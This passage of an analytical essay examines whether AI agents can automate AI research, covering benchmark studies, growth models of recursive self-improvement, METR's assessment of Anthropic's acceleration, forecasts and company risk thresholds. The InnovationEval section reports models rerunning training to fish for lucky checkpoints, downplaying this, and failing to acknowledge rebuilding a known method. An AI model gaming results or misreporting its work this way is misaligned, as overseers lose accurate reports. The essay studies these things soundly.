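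Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, again as judged by Claude. In one case, Claude found the obscure debugging setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The engineer had given it little guidance, but success was easy to check because the right fix would stop the crashes. A task can be open-ended because nobody has specified the method or because nobody has defined success, and agents are much better at the first kind.

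### Did A-Evolve-Training make a discovery?

An agent that keeps whatever raises its score has no reason to check whether the score is still meaningful. In *A-Evolve-Training* (June 2026), Shi, He and colleagues say that their agents did check. Their system at Amazon post-trains a model, which means it further trains a network that already predicts text to make it better at useful tasks. The system trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public NVIDIA contest of logic puzzles.

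The system ran for four rounds with eight agents in each. One agent reran the standard recipe to measure random variation, and the others tried different changes to the training data and settings. A "meta agent" then read the results and wrote the instructions for the next round. It used two scores, an internal development score and the model's score on the contest's public leaderboard.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
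|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's main weakness. They raised the development score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When they gave equation puzzles less weight, the development score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent concluded that equation puzzles were not holding the model back. For the fourth round, it asked for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score. The final model came eighth out of about 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader's 0.87.

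Shi and colleagues overstate the result when they call this "discovery, not only optimisation" because the loop "changed what counted as evidence". People had written the meta agent's permanent instructions, which it could not edit, and had already told it there that the leaderboard was authoritative and that it should watch the gap between the two scores. People had therefore supplied the general lesson, and the leaderboard remained the final evidence throughout.

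The agents worked out which puzzles were causing the gap and checked their explanation by testing it in both directions. So they both designed a test and judged its result, which autoresearch leaves to people and a fixed rule. But the benefit was small, as the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01 in the last round. The leaderboard was not a held-out test either, because the agents consulted it after every round. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their claim rests on a single campaign. Running the system again without the instruction about the gap would show whether the agents could notice the problem unprompted.

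A more recent test in physics comes closer to that. In the test, described in Clark's newsletter, agents received a simulator of heat passing through an unknown material and had to estimate the material's properties using four experiments they designed themselves. In some cases the simulator left out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides, and the agents were not told. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled those cases reliably at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models did so only at their highest reasoning setting. So the best models can sometimes detect a faulty research tool without knowing in advance what is wrong with it, although a faulty simulator is easier to notice when there are real measurements to check it against.

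### Two papers, two rejections

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent research tasks with no score to improve. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave the agent the central question of each paper and asked it to write its own. One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, no longer resembles the data it was built for. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for the conference.

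The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, GPU time, web access and $3,000 to spend on the language model. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper scored 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the workflow software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not fix. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

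The agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left, it stopped looking for a detector and spent the rest of its time arguing that no detector of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

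The agents produced bad papers despite receiving criticism. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, including the hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, but say they can't be sure, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

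Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The original researchers had also spent months on the work, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they published the reviews, and the reviewers describe basic faults that don't depend on a preference for one approach.

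Repeating the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software gave similar results. That agent did find real data, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, leaving little to test the best one properly. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

### Inventing a training method

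A conference paper is hard to grade, and agents might do better at invention if they had a number to aim for. Epoch AI's InnovationEval provides one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which each agent had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the new method's gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and the first two models tested had never seen the SDPO paper.

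GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. The model seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. According to Owen's full report, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement. Anthropic's limits on the model may have contributed to that result.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They reran almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, as a null loop does. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model that happened to score well). The reruns appeared only in passing in its report and not at all in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant reward hacking, and their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The results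 may differ because Epoch's agents had a score they could raise by luck.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results are weak evidence of whether agents can invent methods. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not acknowledge this in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, but neither it nor any other model matched SDPO's published gain.

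Agents may therefore still lack engineering skill as well as ideas. Turning an idea into a working method requires many small decisions, and a researcher has to judge whether a bad early result comes from a flawed idea or faulty code. Fable 5.1 apparently misjudged this, as did the TabPFN agent when it dismissed six approaches in 14 hours.

InnovationEval has tested agents on only one invention so far, SDPO, which Epoch chose because it had worked. Most research projects produce nothing as good, so a typical researcher with the same budget and no internet might also have failed. The results show that these agents could not reproduce one particular success, but they don't show that the agents are worse than most researchers at inventing methods.

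Chi and colleagues tested algorithm design more broadly in AI4AI-Bench, with ten research projects and six AI systems at various levels of reasoning effort. A score of 0.1 matches the project's original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result, such as solving every test problem. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores look worse than they are, because no researcher could reach 1 on most of the projects. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent's version scored below the original or produced nothing usable.

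Between the lowest and highest reasoning effort settings, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues think the extra effort mainly makes agents more likely to attempt these deeper changes. Submissions with deeper changes scored higher on average, but part of that advantage comes from the puzzle project in which imitation learning reached 100%. Without that project, they averaged 0.182 and the other submissions averaged 0.128.

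A few agents also designed good tests. In one project, an agent had to combine 72 versions of an image-recognition model by averaging their weights. Testing one combination took about 190 seconds, so the agent first wrote a program that did it in 0.38 seconds. It then compared five ways of combining the models and recorded two other approaches that had failed. Chi and colleagues describe such work as the exception among the 263 submissions they classified.

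### A difference in kind or a moving limit?

Kirgis and colleagues distinguish verifiable tasks, which a program can score, from open-ended research, and argue that agents can't choose good hypotheses by trying to raise a score. If the two types of work differed in kind, better models would keep improving at scored tasks without getting better at designing tests or judging results.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* provides evidence against that. The company had 18 models work on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5's best run reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. (These are each model's best runs, and results varied a lot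 from run to run.)

None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and nearly all had similar ideas. The stronger models did better because they were better experimenters. Weaker ones dropped an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea when their own code crashed. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests with new random seeds, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly exaggerated estimate of the random variation between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured this variation themselves, and most of the best results came from those runs.

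Agents may also be getting better at invention, although the evidence is thinner. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mainly by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable added new ideas to a more advanced solution that the other two could not improve.

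Progress is harder to see where people have to judge the work. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the most important findings. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The same month, *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research problems that required agents to design their own experiments and measures of success.

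This pattern exists partly because some results are easier to check than others. Companies can train models on millions of tasks that a program scores, but experts take days to grade a research paper. If AI reviewers became reliable, they could check some open-ended work, and companies could use them to train agents to do better research.

But checking can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch's task had a clear numerical score and the agents still did badly. It also matters whether partial progress shows up in the score. A better learning rate helps at once, but a new training method may do worse than the old one until several parts of it work together, and greedy search will discard it before then. Agents can sometimes get past this. In its run for Prime Intellect, when single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved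 it together. Developing a new training method requires continuing through worse results for many more steps. This suggests that agents could get better at inventing methods as models improve, but that their success at tuning is a poor guide to when that will happen.

Agents' ability to choose research questions remains almost untested. People supplied the question in every experiment described here, and Anthropic's 129 cases concerned the next step in an investigation that someone had already begun. The nearest evidence is a single run in which Li, Jin and colleagues let an agent choose the subject of a new benchmark, and the benchmark was too easy to be useful. It also takes a long time to find out whether a question was a good choice. The value of Muon became clear only after other developers had used it to train much larger models, which is too slow a way to score every attempt in an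 automated loop.

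## How does the answer change forecasts of AI progress?

Agents can now do much of the tuning and engineering in AI research, but not yet the rest. How fast AI progresses as a result depends on what share of the work agents take over, what slows down the rest, and whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder to find. We can't determine any of these factors just by calling the process recursive self-improvement. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

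### Two small calculations

Suppose tuning takes up 20% of the time a research project needs, and agents make it free and instant. The project now takes 80% as long, so research goes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. If agents did the same for 90% of the work, research would go ten times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *k*).

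The share of the work that agents do matters much more than how fast they do it. When tuning is 20% of the work, an agent that tunes 50 times as fast as people gives an overall speed-up of 1.24, while an infinitely fast one gives 1.25. The last few per cent matter most, because the maximum speed-up is 10-fold when agents do 90% of the work, 20-fold at 95% and 100-fold at 99%. Two forecasters who agree that agents will soon do nearly all the work can therefore differ tenfold in the speed-up they predict, if one expects a share of 90% and the other 99%.

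The other calculation concerns what happens after a gain. If a loop starts with a gain of 11%, the size of Karpathy's, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total levels off near 24%:

1.11 × 1.055 × 1.0275 × … ≈ 1.24.

If every round raised research efficiency by 11%, efficiency would double about every seven rounds and reach eight times its starting level after 20. MetaRSI's results look less like this steady growth, because its gains fell from 10.9 points in the first term to 1.4 in the fifth.

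The length of a round matters too. If each 11% gain also made the next round 11% faster, an unlimited number of rounds would fit into the time that about ten rounds took at the start. Capabilities would go to infinity in finite time, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Growth would fall short of this long before then, both because of physical limits and because of Amdahl's law, under which a round gets 11% faster only if every part of it does, including the wait for experiments to finish.

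### A model of automated research

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued, in a report for the research organisation Forethought, that automating AI research could cause a "software intelligence explosion". AI systems would improve AI software faster and faster without needing any more chips. The argument rests on a growth model that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s for innovation in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same model, which with *R* for research effort is

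*Ȧ* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

*A* is the efficiency of AI software. If *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. *Ȧ* is how fast *A* is rising. The exponent *λ* allows for people getting in one another's way: at *λ* = 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress, and at lower values it produces less. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

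*g* = *R*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*.

With a fixed number of human researchers, *R* stays the same while *A* rises, so growth slows. AI companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips every year.

Full automation changes *R*. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or better ones. If research effort rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes proportional to

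*A*^(*λ*−*β*).

Progress then speeds up only if the return to research, *r* = *λ* ÷ *β*, is greater than 1. The return is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes a year and *λ* = 1.

| Return to research, *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
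| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If researchers duplicate one another's work, progress accelerates less even when the return is the same. With *r* = 2 and *λ* = 0.5, the four doublings take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months.

Taken literally, the bottom row of the table reaches infinite software efficiency after about three and a half years. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore add a limit on software efficiency. Their model also depends on an estimate of how much AI progress speeds up when a company first puts automated researchers to work. They guess that full automation has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

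In this model, AI development can meet the strictest definition of recursive self-improvement without continuing to accelerate. A company whose AI designed every successor without human help would meet Anthropic's definition, but if *r* were 0.5, its progress would jump at first and then slow down. Good did not allow for this in his argument for an intelligence explosion. Acceleration can also begin before full automation. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for leaving out the possibility of a large speed-up while people were still involved.

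### Is the return high enough?

When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1, the threshold.

Small changes to the inputs can change whether full automation is forecast to make progress explode or fizzle out. The estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for everything that goes into a modern one. With research effort still tripling each year, the lowest estimate implies a return of 0.4, at which progress fizzles out, and the highest implies 2.1, at which it explodes. Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown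 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, and the return is lower.

These estimates also come from a period when people did the research and had more chips each year. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past discoveries help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this, the available training compute limits how much software improvements can help, so a company that stopped buying chips would soon stop benefiting from new ideas. But companies may have found ideas that favor large models because they were scaling up and had reason to look for them, in which case automated researchers with fixed hardware might find other kinds.

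Another objection is to the step from better software to more research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of computing on those tasks. The simple model combines the two, but tuning mainly raises the second. Ten times as many copies of an agent that can't recognise a promising idea would produce ten times as many experiments, but people would still have to do the same share of the work.

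Cunningham and colleagues also work out what acceleration would require today, with people still doing part of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale using many benchmarks. On past trends, 1% more computing, or software that is 1% more efficient, adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, the product

return to research × rise in research productivity per point × points per unit of efficiency

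has to exceed 1. With values of 1 for the first term and 6.5 for the last, each extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the middle term by comparing two dates. In February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. By the spring of 2026, the best model was 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff said it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the average may understate the latest models' contribution.

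### Computing power and other bottlenecks

An autoresearch agent that thought of its next edit instantly would still have to train the small model for five minutes to test it. Research on large models has the same problem at a much larger scale. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. If good research needs experiments in proportion to ideas, a million automated researchers would be waiting for chips most of the time.

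Nobody knows to what extent more thought can replace more experiments. A better researcher can choose more informative tests, run them on smaller models, or find a bug before it wastes a week of computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from how AI companies divided spending between staff and chips, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly vary how much staff and computing each team gets and compare the results. More cheaply, they suggest, companies could ask managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

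Money can ease this bottleneck. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to train still better models. This loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to build data centres and find power for them. Investors currently pay for much of this before the revenue arrives. The loop could still keep capabilities accelerating after the software loop stalls.

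Tuning may produce what Cunningham and colleagues describe as a "growth spurt", in which gains come quickly and then stop. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computing, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, but making it a thousand times as efficient only brings the total to just under 2. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical top speed can at most double in speed. Agents do best where results are easy to check, so early progress may be fast, but it may not last even if the loop was briefly strong enough to sustain itself.

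A feedback loop could also accelerate without making AI much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. If AI became very good at optimising software but stayed mediocre at most other work, the loop would still run, because only the narrow capabilities feed back into it. A narrow search could therefore produce real acceleration in those capabilities. They consider this more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, although a system built to optimise benchmarks might also discover something general, such as a much more efficient way for models to learn.

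### AlphaEvolve and the model it runs on

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the clearest public example of an AI system making a narrow improvement to its own training. It is an agent in which Gemini, the company's language model, proposes changes to programs. Automatic tests score each version, and the best ones are saved as starting points for later attempts. This is a narrow search through an open space of programs. One of its targets was a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work into pieces, which made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

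Amdahl's law also explains the gap between 23% and 1%. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own running time, so if that cut total training time by 1%, the routine must have taken up only about 5% of it. Removing the routine entirely would have saved at most that 5%.

AlphaEvolve closed a loop that autoresearch leaves open, since Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models, which could then run AlphaEvolve. The numbers from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this loop amplified the gain. Saving 1% of training time is like having 1% more computing, which adds about 0.065 points on the capabilities index. Each point makes research 9% more productive, so productivity rises by about 0.6%. With a return of 1, this eventually makes software 0.6% more efficient, which leads to a further gain of 0.35%, and so on. The total gain levels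 off at about 2.5%.

That is a useful multiplier but far from an explosion. A thousand separate gains of this size would add up to something enormous, though, and the calculation doesn't limit how many an agent can find. It shows only that the first gain doesn't produce the rest by itself. The calculation also assumes that faster training makes better models. If Google simply finished training 1% earlier, the model that ran AlphaEvolve next would have been the same.

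### If most progress is incremental

Anthropic expects "compounding acceleration" in AI progress even if Claude never develops good judgement about research. It argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, work it says Claude already excels at. It quotes Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. If AI can automate the perspiration, it can automate most of the progress. A person who spends all day setting directions while Claude does everything else can steer far more projects than before.

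The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Suppose setting directions is 5% of the work and Claude does the rest instantly. Research would then go 20 times as fast, which would be extraordinary, but it would not keep accelerating unless people also set directions faster and faster or handed that work over too. Anthropic describes a version of this problem at the company. Claude writes code faster than people can check it, so human review has become a bottleneck, and staff produce many more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

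Judgement also affects how many experiments are needed. If one experiment in 20 succeeds when an experienced researcher chooses them and one in 200 succeeds when an agent does, the agent has to run ten times as many to get the same number of successes, and each one uses computing. On this view, the choice of direction determines how fast research advances even if it takes only a few minutes a day. Anthropic could reply that agents can be wrong often if each experiment uses little enough computing, as with autoresearch, where most attempts fail. That holds for five-minute runs on one GPU, but not for a decision about what to train on a hundred thousand chips for three months.

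As evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, Anthropic cites a test in which a judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's own next move at 64% of the moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic reports in a footnote that on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If strong and weak moves were equally common, a model with those two success rates would win about 42% of comparisons. Claude therefore seems more useful as a second opinion when a project has gone wrong than as a replacement for the person in charge.

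Anthropic considers three possible futures. In the first, progress levels off, because judgement does not come from scaling or because chips and energy run short. In the second, AI does most of the work while people keep setting directions and judging results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends only on computing power. Anthropic thinks the second is most likely on present evidence. It considers the first unlikely because none of the trends it measures has started to level off.

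### How much faster is Anthropic already?

In November 2026 the evaluator METR published the first detailed outside measurement of acceleration at a leading AI company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark results for released and unreleased models, as well as data on computing, staff numbers and AI use.

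METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

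Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that includes other companies' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

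AI's share of this is harder to estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI, so AI multiplied its pace by about 1.7. By Amdahl's law, that would require agents to do at least 40% of the work. If tuning takes only about 20% of research time, automating it can't account for all of AI's effect. This inference is loose because a benchmark index may not rise in proportion to the speed of research.

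Outsiders can't check much of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. It warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. As Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion matters a great deal for forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

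Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

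Claims of much larger gains for individual staff are compatible with a doubling of the overall pace. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI helps as much as having every employee work four hours for each hour they work now, including meetings and thinking, and considers that very unlikely. A wider survey suggests one reason for caution, since technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work (METR, 2026). Anthropic has also said that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used that figure to calculate that coding agents alone must have made researchers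 more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

Even if all these figures were right, they would not show that the loop sustains itself. METR compared two periods, and a company whose pace has doubled once may stay at the new pace. Anthropic also kept adding chips and staff, while a self-sustaining acceleration would continue without those additions. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and METR's November conclusion is therefore consistent with theirs. Their conclusion would be contradicted if the pace kept rising by more than the added chips and staff could explain.

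### METR's time horizons

METR's other main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In June, Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, down from an earlier seven.

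If the trend continued for a year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Many tasks in AI research are shorter than that. But a model with that horizon might still be unable to replace a researcher for seven weeks, because the measure covers mostly software tasks whose answers a program can check. A 50% success rate is also too low for work in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

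Passing a check can also overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Notes* summarises research in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The agents in that study are older than today's, so the share may have fallen. The time horizon is good evidence about the part of the work labelled *p* in Amdahl's law, but poor evidence about the rest.

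### What the forecasters disagree about

In May 2026, Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's report, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. He reasons, much as the company does, that most progress is incremental and that models may acquire judgement too. If both are true, today's tuning loops are early versions of the whole process of building a successor.

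Others have extended the trends further. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, as saying that Anthropic's internal figures suggest Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder for AI than the ones it has already taken over. Earlier, in February 2026, Kwa described a simple eight-parameter model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

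Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, rejected that assumption in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argued that language models can't learn on the job as people do. A new employee becomes valuable by noticing mistakes, picking up context and improving over months, while a model starts each session much as it started the last. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. If he is right, an agent that tunes its own workflow has only a weak substitute for learning, and higher scores on short tasks will not make it a researcher. Most of the systems that now rewrite their memory and instructions did not exist when Patel wrote. Such systems gained little from practice on RecurSciBench, which suggests that his objection still applies. But he also expected very rapid change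 once someone solved the problem, because every copy of a model could share what the others had learned.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect the pace at which people and organisations change to determine AI's effects on society. They give no date because they think the date when a model could build its successor would not settle when the world changes.

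| Forecaster | Forecast | Premise about tuning and self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its successor | Skill at incremental work covers most of research, and judgement may follow |
| Todd | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research plausible by the end of 2027 | The remaining tasks will yield as quickly as the earlier ones did |
| Patel | Even odds by 2032 of an AI that learns on the job like a person | Success on short tasks does not add up to learning from experience |
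| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Rapid gains in capability, with slower effects on society | Checkable and open-ended work are far apart, and institutions limit the effects |

Some of these forecasts could come true together, because they cover different things. Clark's forecast is about what an AI system could do, Todd's is about what happens inside one company, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's is about what happens outside it. In 2028, an AI might build a successor that is far better at writing software, while hospitals and courts work much as before. That would be the narrow acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

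The main disagreement is about the work that agents can't yet do. Clark and Todd think this work is shrinking, Patel thinks it requires an ability that current models lack, and Kapoor and his co-authors think it is where progress is slowest. In Amdahl's terms, they disagree about whether *p* will go from 90% to 99% as easily as it went from 50% to 90%. Forecasters also estimated the speed of progress before any of the 2026 results. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert saw a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) an 8% chance, that the combined growth of computing and software efficiency would triple by 2029. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, his forecast was too low, but the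 dispute over the remaining work is unresolved.

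## How does the answer change risk assessment?

Forecasters can wait to see whether agents take over the rest of AI research, but the companies that build the agents have to decide beforehand which abilities would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for AI that does AI research. Most of these thresholds concern how fast AI progresses or how many researchers an AI could replace, so a company could cross one even if no one has settled whether its tuning loops count as self-improvement.

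### What the three companies watch for

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that capabilities rise twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities. The two measures differ greatly. In March, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, but in August the company said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

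An earlier version of the policy compared AI with people instead. One of its thresholds was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work". In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the decision was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic published the complete rewrite of the policy two weeks later.

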